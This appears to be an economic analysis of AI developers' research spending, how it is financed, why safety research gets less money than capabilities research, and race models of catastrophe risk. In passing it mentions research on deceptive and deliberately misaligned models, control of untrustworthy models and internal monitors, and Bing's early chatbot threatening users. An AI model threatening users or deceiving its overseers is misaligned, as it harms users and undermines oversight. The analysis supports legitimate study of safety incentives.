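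It is also debatable whether training a model for release is research or production, but the answer makes little difference to the totals. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared what three AI developers spent on research computing with the estimated cost of training the models they released. In 2024, final training accounted for 9.6 percent of OpenAI's research computing spending. The share was 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax, both Chinese companies. The rest of the spending at all three went on experiments, synthetic training data and models that the companies never released.

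Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. If those five used half and devoted 60 percent of that to research, their research would take 30 percent of the world's total.

### Inside the AI developers

Most AI developers' research budgets are private or included in the accounts of larger companies without being reported separately. Epoch AI compiled the spending of three developers from press reports and from documents that two of them published when they went public.

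| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.5 billion | $53 million | $27 million |
| Expenses | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |
| Research computing, share of expenses | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Computing for customers | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30%, including other costs | 15% | 23% |
| Other costs | | 27% | 15% |

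MiniMax spent three times as much on research computing as on its entire staff, and Z.ai spent two and a half times as much. In research generally, by contrast, most of the money goes to salaries.

The Anthropic column relies on the company's projections from near the end of 2025, and its total is probably too low. Those projections implied a loss of $5.2 billion for the year, though on a measure that leaves out some costs. Anthropic has since disclosed an operating loss of more than $8 billion (Almazora 2026, *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*).

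Anthropic's spending has grown greatly since then. A caption on the web page of Buntz's *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development* (2026) puts its research and development spending for the first half of 2026 at $9.74 billion, more than that of Merck, Eli Lilly, Johnson & Johnson or Pfizer. Anthropic spent about 60 percent of its $16.3 billion revenue for those six months on research, nearly eight times the average rate in research-heavy American industries in 2005. Spending at this rate makes sense only if the company and its investors expect much larger profits later.

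Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Josh You's analysis for Epoch AI, *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. OpenAI's computing bill has been tripling every year.

Some of that growth reflects higher prices. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in the third quarter Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing contracts, which the company says cost "significantly more" than its long-term ones. If they cost twice as much, which is only a guess, the premium for getting computing quickly would have been a quarter of Anthropic's whole computing bill. Part of the research money would then already be going to higher prices for scarce chips.

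### Do customers or investors pay?

Investors paid for most of Anthropic's work in 2025, but customers now cover nearly all of it.

| Period | Revenue | Operating costs | Share that revenue covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | about $4.5 billion | more than $12.5 billion | about a third |
| First half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | $17.0 billion | 96% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $17.5 billion | 97% |

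The half-year figures come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), and the quarterly ones from Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). The third-quarter costs include a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations, without which Anthropic would have made an operating profit. Its reported net losses are much larger, at $80.7 billion for the first half, but most of that is an accounting charge for the increased value of its convertible notes and similar financing.

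If Anthropic's revenue is applied first to all its other expenses, the remainder covered about 93 percent of its research spending in the first half of 2026. Most of the money Anthropic has raised from investors is unspent. It had raised $141 billion and had $131 billion on hand, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). In November it planned to sell another 801 million shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise $56 billion to $63 billion before fees (Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026)).

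OpenAI has published less. Its revenue was running at $40 billion a year in August 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026), though OpenAI and Anthropic may measure revenue differently. OpenAI also raised $120 billion from investors in the first quarter, out of roughly $140 billion raised by all generative AI companies. In the second quarter, Anthropic raised $65 billion of the $70 billion total, according to James (2026), *GenAI funding falls in Q2 2026*. Smaller developers such as Z.ai, whose revenue covered less than a tenth of its expenses, still depend almost entirely on investors.

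### How much of the value do developers keep?

Nobody has a good estimate of the value that AI models create, so the fraction their developers keep is unknown. The available evidence suggests that developers have difficulty keeping that value. Anthropic's revenue rose by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters of 2026, but it would have risen by about $6 billion without price cuts and discounts, so about a tenth of the potential increase went to customers within three months.

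Rivals can also learn from a leading developer without paying for its experiments. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own model. A company that knows which methods work can skip many of the failed experiments, so it should use a larger share of its research computing for final training, as MiniMax does. But Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, so the evidence from these three companies isn't enough to establish how much imitators save.

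Investors are nevertheless betting that a few companies will keep large profits. They valued Anthropic at $965 billion in the funding round that Buntz describes. For investors to earn 10 percent a year on that sum, the company would eventually need profits of about $97 billion a year, or 0.3 percent of American GDP. In the profit model, research on this scale is worthwhile only if companies earn such profits and do not quickly lose them to imitators.

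### How large are the bills next to GDP?

One percentage point of American GDP is roughly $300 billion a year. The next table compares that with the developers' spending, though some of the figures cover only computing.

| Spending | Dollars a year | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, research computing, 2024 | $5 billion | 0.02% |
| Anthropic, all research, at the rate of early 2026 | $19.5 billion | 0.07% |
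| Anthropic, all computing, at the rate of late 2026 | $40 billion | 0.13% |
| OpenAI, research computing in 2026, if it tripled twice | $45 billion | 0.15% |
| All AI research by American businesses, 2023 | $65 billion | 0.2% |

The OpenAI figure for 2026 is an extrapolation and could easily be wrong, because the company may have used more of its new computing to serve customers than assumed. If it is roughly right, OpenAI and Anthropic together now spend about $65 billion a year on research, as much as all American businesses spent on AI research in 2023. Most of that spending has been added since 2024. The two companies would then be adding about 0.1 percentage points of GDP to American research spending each year, about as fast as whole countries have usually raised the share of GDP they spend on research.

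To add a full percentage point, their combined bill would have to grow by another $300 billion, to more than five times its present size. If the bill tripled every year, that would take about a year and a half. Revenue would have to grow at a similar pace, or investors would have to make up the difference. Anthropic's revenue grew by 144 percent in the second quarter of 2026 and by 47 percent in the third. It would more than quadruple in a year if quarterly growth stayed at 47 percent, but growth could slow further.

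### Research about AI, or research by AI?

AI can raise research spending because companies do more research on AI, or because AI systems make research more worthwhile. The data through 2023 almost entirely reflect the first cause, since AI systems could do little research on their own then. The St. Louis Fed's *The Changing Face of U.S. Corporate R&D Investment* (2026) reports that AI's share of American corporate research rose from about 3 percent in 2019 to 9 percent in 2023. Its detailed findings appear in EconoTimes' *US businesses fund larger share of corporate research spending* (2026).

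Business research equaled 2.65 percent of GDP in 2023, so the rise in AI's share added about 0.16 percentage points. Total American research spending rose by 0.3 percentage points of GDP between 2019 and 2024. AI may account for about half of that increase, though companies classify their own spending, the categories overlap, and some companies probably relabeled old projects as AI.

Since 2025, AI systems have been doing much more of the research at AI companies. No official statistics separate the computing that runs AI researchers from the computing that runs their experiments, so the best available clue is the pattern across industries. If cheaper research were leading companies in general to do much more of it, budgets should also be rising at drug makers and car makers, which can buy the same AI agents as software companies. But life-science budgets grew by only 2 percent in early 2026,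 and research on cars and aircraft shrank.

AI could still be affecting research in those industries despite their flat budgets, since companies can do more research for the same money when it gets cheaper. Germany's flat spending and shrinking research staff are consistent with computing replacing people, but a simpler explanation is that its car makers, who do much of the country's business research, are struggling.

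If AI's own research work is already raising research spending, it is most likely doing so inside the AI companies. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", which means using its models to build better ones. According to Rijo, the company told investors in November that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. A company that expects each dollar of computing to yield faster progress has a reason to buy more, but so does a company with many more customers, and Anthropic had both reasons in 2026.

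### Could the boom reverse?

Some people financing AI already doubt that its revenue will justify the spending. Shares in CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN, which rent computing to AI companies, fell by more than 30 percent in October 2026.

Earlier booms left research higher than before, but some of the gains were later lost. American research intensity had lost about half of its space-race gain by 1978 and about two-fifths of its dot-com gain by 2005. Ordinary recessions have done less damage. American research spending barely fell in 2009, and business research in the OECD did not fall in 2020.

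The AI boom is in some ways more exposed than most research. It relies on a handful of companies, and American companies in general have been running down their cash reserves, probably to pay for research. Firms that do a lot of research tend to hold more cash, as the St. Louis Fed's *Financing R&D Spending* (2026) explains.

On the other hand, Anthropic can't easily stop buying computing. It has committed to spend about $895 billion over the next two decades, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. That averages about $45 billion a year, slightly more than its current computing bill. If customer demand collapsed, the company would still owe the money and could run experiments on the idle chips. Other developers could probably rent computing cheaply. Research spending might then fall while the amount of research held up, at least until the chips wore out.

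## Why would safety research get less money than capabilities research?

Companies pay for most AI research, so they decide how to divide it between capabilities and safety. They have an economic reason to favour capabilities. A company sells what its systems can do, but it bears only part of the harm when one of them fails, and it often publishes what it learns about safety for others to use.

### A model of the split

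Suppose a company spends C on capabilities research and S on safety research, and the value of each to society grows with the logarithm of the spending. This means that every doubling of a research budget adds the same amount of value. If the company keeps a fraction a of the value of capabilities research and a fraction b of the value of safety research, then:

profit = a × V × ln(C) + b × V × ln(S) − C − S

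V sets the scale of the benefits and is the same for both kinds of research. An extra dollar of capabilities research earns the company a × V ÷ C, so it keeps spending until that falls to one dollar. The same holds for safety, which gives:

C = a × V and S = b × V

Suppose a company would spend $1 billion each on capabilities and safety research if it cared about everyone's benefit, but it keeps only 10 percent of the value of capabilities research and 2 percent of the value of safety research. If its spending is proportional to the share it keeps, it spends $100 million on capabilities and $20 million on safety, a split of 83 to 17. It therefore underfunds capabilities by a factor of ten and safety by a factor of fifty.

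In this argument, safety research gets less money only because companies keep a smaller fraction of its value than they do for capabilities research. A company that kept 2 percent of the value of both would divide its money equally, though it would spend very little. The argument therefore needs evidence that companies keep less of the value of safety research in particular, in addition to the general finding that they keep perhaps a tenth to a third of what their research is worth.

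The result also depends on the assumption that the payoff is logarithmic. If the payoff is instead proportional to R^k, where R is research spending, then spending is proportional to the captured value raised to the power 1 ÷ (1 − k). The next table keeps the 10 and 2 percent figures and changes only how quickly returns to research fall.

| Payoff from research | Capabilities | Safety |
|---|---|---|
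| Returns fall faster than with a logarithm (k = −1) | 69% | 31% |
| Logarithm | 83% | 17% |
| k = 0.2 | 88% | 12% |
| k = 0.5 | 96% | 4% |

Safety gets the smaller share in every row, but the size of its share is sensitive to something nobody has measured.

### Why a company might keep less of safety's value

Many of the people an AI failure would hurt are not the developer's customers. If a criminal uses a model to break into a hospital's computers, the attack harms the hospital and its patients, and nobody may trace it to the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that companies have less reason to prevent harm that is spread over many people, arrives late or is hard to trace.

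Safety research can also be a public good in two ways. First, any developer can use a published finding, such as a method for detecting deception in a model, without paying for it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that such spillovers, together with upfront costs, probably leave exploratory safety research undersupplied. Second, when a company's finding makes a worldwide catastrophe less likely, everyone is safer, including its rivals, even if the company keeps the finding secret.

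Secrecy would let a company keep more of the value of a finding. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a forum post, suggests that laboratories may keep safety work secret because corporate customers pay for reliability and safer models are often more useful. If secrecy raised the share of value kept by the company in the example from 2 to 6 percent, the company would triple its safety budget to $60 million. But rivals would learn nothing from the results, so the research would be worth less to society.

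There is little direct evidence that AI companies underinvest in safety. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found no direct studies of safety investment in the AI market, so it relies on economic theory and on studies of other industries with high fixed costs, low costs per extra customer and strong network effects. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. That is a sign of weak incentives, but it also means that some of the shortfall is in using safety methods rather than in research.

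### Safety work that sells

Training on human feedback is a clear example of safety research that paid for itself. People compare a model's answers, and the developer adjusts the model to give more of the kind they prefer. Researchers first developed the technique to make AI systems do what people want. It also made chatbots far more helpful, because a model trained this way responds to the user's request instead of just continuing the text. Any company selling a chatbot would now pay for this research even if it didn't care about safety.

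Business customers also want systems that don't embarrass them. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies an AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency bears the cost. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from its rivals, so the agencies together spend more on safety than would maximise their joint profit.

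The supplier in Tsoy's model bears none of the accident costs but still has a reason to invest in safety, because agencies will pay more for safer AI. It may invest too little, however, because it has to share the gain with the agencies when they bargain over the fee. Tsoy considers ordinary errors that more training data can reduce, and leaves out catastrophic risks. An agency will pay to avoid a lawsuit from a customer, but it has little reason to pay for protection against a disaster that would hurt mostly other people.

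Demand for safety also depends on who the customers are. According to *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a discussion paper from the American security think tank CNAS, governments and businesses tend to be more cautious buyers than consumers, who often know too little about the risks. When a developer uses its best models for its own research, there is no outside buyer to demand safety, and outsiders can see little of what happens.

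Reputation and the law give developers further reasons to care about safety. Microsoft's reputation suffered when an early version of its Bing chatbot threatened users. But fear of lawsuits can also discourage safety research, because a company that demonstrates how its own models could deceive people may find it harder to argue later that it didn't know about the risk.

Some research sold as safety work may really be capabilities research. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared models' scores on safety tests with their scores on general ability, and found that about half of the safety tests largely tracked general ability. These included tests of truthfulness and of some kinds of alignment, meaning how well a model does what people intend. A company gets these improvements anyway as its models become more capable. But resistance to attackers who adapt their methods had little connection with general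 ability, and the risk that a model could help make weapons got worse as ability rose. Research on such problems is therefore less likely to happen as a by-product of building better products.

### Which kinds of safety research pay

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. For each of eleven kinds of research, they asked whether it would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful. They did not estimate how much of the value a developer keeps, so the last column of the table is a rough judgement based on their analysis.

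| Kind of research | Papers | What the developer gains | Share of value kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from human feedback | 31 | More helpful products, fewer offensive replies | High |
| Robustness to unusual inputs and attacks | 10 | Sales for high-stakes uses, such as surgery | High |
| Honesty | 3 | Fewer false answers | High |
| Interpretability (explaining how models work inside) | 19 | Recruits, and perhaps better designs | Medium |
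| Safety evaluations | 9 | Evidence for regulators and customers | Medium |
| Unlearning dangerous knowledge | 2 | Easier compliance with privacy law | Medium |
| Controlling models that may be untrustworthy | 0 | Use of models it could not otherwise deploy | Medium |
| Power-seeking | 3 | Little, and limits could make products less useful | Low |
| Safety by design | 2 | Little for current products | Low |
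| Deliberately misaligned test models | 1 | Little, and possible bad publicity | Low |
| Interactions between AI systems | 0 | Some usefulness, but little blame for failures | Low |

The three kinds marked "high" account for 44 of the 80 papers, and the four marked "low" account for only six. The split model predicts roughly this pattern when applied within safety research instead of between safety and capabilities.

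This publication pattern is weak evidence, though, because paper counts are a poor measure of spending and companies do not publish everything. Robustness work is especially likely to stay private, since attackers could learn from it, so the true pattern may be stronger. Some gaps may also reflect difficulty or timing. In 2024, for example, AI systems were not yet capable enough for much useful research on power-seeking. Profit also does not explain everything, since most of the interpretability papers came from Anthropic, whose researchers also pioneered deliberately misaligned test models, one of the least profitable kinds of research on the list.

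### What a race does to safety

A company may neglect safety even when it would lose everything in a disaster, because taking care slows it down. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple model of this in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has an ability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is its ability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins.

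The winning team's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, and 0 after a disaster. Here e measures enmity, so when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's ability, including its own. If one of n teams cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε ÷ μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, so the gain is ε × s × e ÷ μ. The team would have won anyway with probability 1 ÷ n, and in that case it now has an extra chance ε of disaster. It stops cutting when the gain and the loss are equal:

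ε × s × e ÷ μ = ε ÷ n, so s = μ ÷ (e × n)

With five teams, μ of 2 and e of 1, safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60 percent. With two teams, safety reaches its maximum of 1 and the risk disappears. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the cases in which teams know their own ability or everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 2:

| What teams know | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
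|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Their own ability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's ability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

More teams and more enmity make disaster more likely in each of these cases. So does knowing how capable the teams are, because a team that learns it is weak will gamble, and a leader that sees a close rival will cut safety to stay ahead. With private information and a large μ, however, adding teams can reduce the risk, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that gambled.

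The model assumes that one team takes the whole prize, that teams choose their level of safety only once, and that safety work always slows a team down. The last assumption is doubtful for work such as training on human feedback. A company could also free up computing for safety research by giving its customers less of it. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026) models a laboratory that divides its computing between capabilities research, safety research and customers. In one scenario, moving computing from customers to safety lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to 51 percent without delaying any new capability. The laboratory would lose revenue, though, and in a real race that would probably slow its later progress somewhat.

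Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that split their resources between speed and safety while racing to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most mental tasks). When the same total resources are spread across more firms, each firm puts a larger fraction into speed. Above a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect success to do them more harm than good, because each would suffer from a rival's catastrophe even if it dropped out.

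In this model, larger budgets always bring the AI sooner, but their effect on safety depends on the number of firms. Giving each firm more resources lowers the risk from the AI it builds when there are fewer firms than the critical number, and raises it when there are more. Making research cheaper could therefore also raise or lower the risk.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates that three competing laboratories would take 18 months to go from AI that automates coding to AI that surpasses human experts in every field, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that served their joint interests, they would take 69 months, and the chance would fall to about 4 percent. Forcing every laboratory to raise its safety research from 5 to 25 percent of its computing, without slowing the race, would lower the chance only to 54 percent.

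Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 percent from another group's scenario, and sets the strength of competition so that the laboratories choose to race at that speed. The model shows what would follow if laboratories raced that fast, but it provides no evidence about whether they do.

In the same model, laboratories slow to the cooperative pace if they all publish their capabilities findings at once, because no laboratory can get ahead. Publication would also even out the split in the earlier example. If the company kept only 2 percent of the value of capabilities research, it would spend $20 million each on safety and capabilities. But it would do this by cutting capabilities research, without spending any more on safety.

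Knowing what rivals are doing can make a race safer. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that share a growing risk of disaster and can each stop developing at any time. Once the risk is high enough, each wants to stop if the other does. If they can see each other stop immediately, both stop by a definite point. If they find out too slowly, they may race until disaster strikes. Armstrong and colleagues find that knowing rivals' ability encourages corner-cutting, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's model knowing rivals' conduct helps. Even that can backfire when firms only partly trust each other, since each may wait for the other to stop first.

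People seem to behave somewhat as race models predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of volunteers repeatedly chose between safe development and a faster, better-paid unsafe option that built up a risk to themselves. Their choices depended on their taste for risk, but also on how they had started, what their opponent did and whether they were falling behind. Volunteers are a poor stand-in for company boards, but the result makes the models harder to dismiss as pure theory.

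There are arguments on the other side. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that a firm may delay a product's release to learn from its rivals' mistakes. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the common view that racing is each side's best choice whatever the other does. It argues that people overestimate the prize and that racing makes opponents race too. If companies came to believe this, e would be smaller and the pressure on safety would ease. But current spending on AI suggests that most investors believe the prize is large.

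### How much would it be worth spending?

The split model assumes that safety and capabilities research are equally valuable. Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, tries to directly estimate the value of one part of safety, preventing human extinction. American government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules. At that value, a person would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1 percent chance of death, which is more than annual American GDP per person.

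By the same figure, a company would capture little of this value. Avoiding a 1 percent risk would be worth $34 trillion to 340 million Americans. At Anthropic's $965 billion valuation, a 1 percent chance of losing the whole company costs its investors about $10 billion, or 0.03 percent of the $34 trillion. If a company captures 10 percent of the value of its capabilities research, research whose only benefit was preventing extinction would get about 0.3 percent of the budget. Owners and staff also value their own lives, but even 10,000 of them at $100,000 each would add only $1 billion.

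In Jones's model, one typical person divides their income between consumption and reducing a one-time risk of extinction, whether through research or anything else that lowers the risk. The person cares only about people alive today. In the baseline, the risk is 1 percent and arrives after ten years. Half of it is removable, and spending a full year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part. Each further dollar removes less risk than the one before, following an exponential curve.

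In Jones's model, the country should spend 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1 to 0.67 percent. Jones then varies one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Best spending, share of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP eliminates only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
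| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

Jones also ran ten million simulations with assumptions drawn at random from wide ranges. The best share averaged 8.1 percent. It was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of runs and zero in 33 percent, mostly when the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it.

These numbers appear to contain a mistake. Jones calculates that removing all the removable risk is worth about 60 percent of one year's GDP, so removing two-thirds of it is worth about 40 percent. But spending 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years to remove that two-thirds costs about 160 percent of one year's GDP, four times what it is worth. The cause seems to be that the model measures the value of life in years of consumption but measures spending against a whole ten-year period, which makes spending look a tenth as expensive as it is.

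With both in the same units, the first dollar of spending in the baseline returns only about 42 cents, so the best amount to spend is zero. That amount becomes positive once the risk passes about 2.4 percent. If one future generation also counts, it is about 2.7 percent of GDP even at a 1 percent risk. At a 5 percent risk, it is about 8 percent of GDP. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimates of the risk were 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question, though they were not estimating it for the next ten years alone. The case for very large spending can therefore survive the correction only for people who think the risk is several times Jones's baseline or who give weight to future generations.

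Nobody knows how much risk a dollar of safety work removes. Jones assumes a value and varies it from almost no effect to almost total effect. The exponential curve also makes the first billion dollars hardly more useful than the thousandth. In the baseline, spending $1 billion a year for ten years would eliminate only about one part in 4,000 of the removable risk. If a few early projects could do much more than that, modest spending would be an excellent investment, but spending trillions would still be a waste. The United States also couldn't find enough qualified people to spend 15.8 percent of GDP well, since that is more than four times what it now spends on all research.

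A break-even calculation doesn't need the curve. At Jones's value of life, and with his allowance for the ten-year wait, a $10 billion safety programme pays for itself if it lowers the chance of extinction by about three in a million. Anyone who thinks the risk is around 1 percent, and that research can reduce it at all, will probably find a reduction of that size easy to believe, but this is still a judgement because no experiment could detect a change that small.

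## How is effort divided between capabilities and safety now, and what would automation change?

The split model predicts that a company will spend less on safety research than on capabilities research, because it keeps less of the value that safety research creates. The few measures of the split fit that prediction, though each counts something different and most leave out the largest developers' internal spending.

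### How large is safety's share?

The Emerging Technology Observatory, a research project at Georgetown University, estimated that about 2 percent of the AI papers published between 2017 and 2022 were about safety. It used software to sort the papers, so the figure depends on which papers the software classified as safety research. Paper counts could also overstate safety's share of company research, because companies usually have less to lose by publishing a safety result than by publishing a better way to train models.

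Stephen McAleese estimated in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* that about 600 people worldwide worked full-time on technical safety research in 2025, and another 500 on related work such as policy. He counted mainly people who work on catastrophic risks, which leaves out many who work on everyday problems such as offensive answers from chatbots. The share of AI researchers who work on technical safety depends on how many ordinary software engineers are counted as researchers. The 600 would be 1.2 percent of 50,000 researchers but 0.3 percent of 200,000.

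Outside grants for safety research are tiny next to company budgets. Open Philanthropy, an American charitable funder, offered $40 million for technical safety research in early 2025, and the UK's AI Security Institute announced a £15 million alignment fund with several partners that July. Together these come to about $60 million, roughly a thousandth of the $65 billion that American businesses spent on AI R&D in 2023. Other funders also give money, but even five times this total would be less than half a percent of that spending.

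Computing power would be the most useful measure of how AI developers split effort between capabilities and safety, since they spend more on it than on staff. But they guard the figures closely. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) rate data on how a developer divides its computing as highly sensitive. They also note that in 2024 many leading developers stopped disclosing even how much computing they used for their models' main training runs. The 5 percent share for safety in Gan's race model is an assumption.

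In July 2023 OpenAI made the best-known promise about computing power. It set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves, and pledged it 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by then, over four years. In May 2024 both leaders of the team, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left OpenAI. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and OpenAI dissolved the team that month. *Fortune* reported, citing unnamed people, that the team never received anything close to 20 percent and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

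The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered 20 percent of the computing OpenAI had secured by a certain date, and the company's computing bill was tripling every year. At that rate, 20 percent of one year's computing is about 2 percent of the total two years later.

### What developers promised in 2026

The pledges of 2026 are mostly about the pace of capabilities progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic had always devoted a "substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI's risks, but that this was no longer enough. He argued that capabilities also had to advance more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up.

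Slowing down can help even if safety research gets no extra money. Suppose a safety team finishes 100 projects a year. If the company trains a new generation of models every six months, the team finishes 50 projects per generation. Waiting nine months between generations raises that to 75.

At the end of November, Amodei followed this with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposed legislation and described what Anthropic was already doing. The company had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay was mainly to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve its alignment. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for capabilities research (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic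 CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

The clearest change in the split is in staff. *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Anthropic plans to move more than 100 additional engineers to safety. That is about a sixth of McAleese's worldwide count of technical safety researchers, although engineers who write security software may not be doing research. We can't turn the number into a share without the sizes of the teams they are leaving and joining.

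Deutscher also reports that OpenAI took a similar step with its next flagship model. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day as Amodei's essay, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Such a limit would eventually leave less capabilities research worth doing, but it does not commit OpenAI to any particular spending on safety.

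Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports that a model from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group he belongs to, implies that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because the rest of the company's research continues. He thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

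The waiting period has a larger effect in the same model. If Anthropic kept to a 14-day wait the whole time AI was taking over AI research, full automation of that research would arrive about two weeks later and automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days at first. Lifland estimates that this would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These estimates are medians of very wide ranges.

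Some readers doubted that the delay set Anthropic back. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a LessWrong post containing the passage, one person asked whether the company might have finished a round of pretraining and be using its chips for the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Outsiders can't rule this out. Another commenter replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause that the chief executive had announced so publicly.

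The delay went further than investors had reason to expect. In October, Mowshowitz took Anthropic's share filing to mean that the company would admit outside evaluators on its own but would slow down only if the whole industry did.

Amodei argues that steps like these can spread through ordinary competition. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and he says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. In the split model, this raises the share of safety work's value that a company keeps, because safety work now also helps it recruit. The evidence is Amodei's own experience, and the practices that impress recruits may not be the ones that reduce risk most.

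Developers can also change what they do within safety research. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* announced that Anthropic's interpretability team would focus less on fully explaining how neural networks work and more on safety work that could be useful within 18 months. Anthropic already runs monitors on its products that are based on tools for translating a model's internal activity into text, though the team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be a main defence. The new priorities move the team towards research whose value the company can keep, and probably make the team's budget easier to justify.

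### What cheaper research does to the split

Suppose automation halves the cost of both kinds of research. In the split model, the company still spends $100 million on capabilities and $20 million on safety, and gets twice as much of each. With a different payoff curve it might spend more in total, but the ratio stays the same as long as both kinds of research share that curve.

Now suppose capabilities research becomes four times cheaper and safety research only twice as cheap. Both are bargains compared with before, but a unit of safety research now costs twice as much relative to a unit of capabilities research. What the company does about this depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily it replaces one with the other when their relative price changes:

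change in the ratio of safety to capabilities spending = 2^(1 − elasticity)

If the elasticity is 2, the company treats safety and capabilities research as easy substitutes. Perhaps it sees a safer model and a more capable model as two ways to win the same customers, and picks whichever is cheaper to make. When the relative price of safety research doubles, the amount the company does, relative to capabilities research, falls to a quarter of its previous level (2 to the power of −2). Since each unit has twice the relative price, relative spending falls to a half.

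If the elasticity is 0.5, capabilities and safety research are complements, meaning that each is worth more alongside the other. For example, a company can't sell an agent that manages people's bank accounts until the agent is trustworthy, however capable it is. The amount of safety research relative to capabilities research then falls only to about 71 percent of its old level. Since each unit of safety research now costs twice as much relative to capabilities research, relative spending on safety rises by about 41 percent.

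The table keeps the company's total budget at $120 million and compares the research it gets with what it did before the costs fell.

| Relationship | Elasticity | Capabilities spending | Safety spending | Capabilities research | Safety research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy substitutes | 2 | $109 million | $11 million | 4.4 times | 1.1 times |
| Logarithmic split model | 1 | $100 million | $20 million | 4.0 times | 2.0 times |
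| Complements | 0.5 | $94 million | $26 million | 3.7 times | 2.6 times |
| Fixed proportions | 0 | $86 million | $34 million | 3.4 times | 3.4 times |

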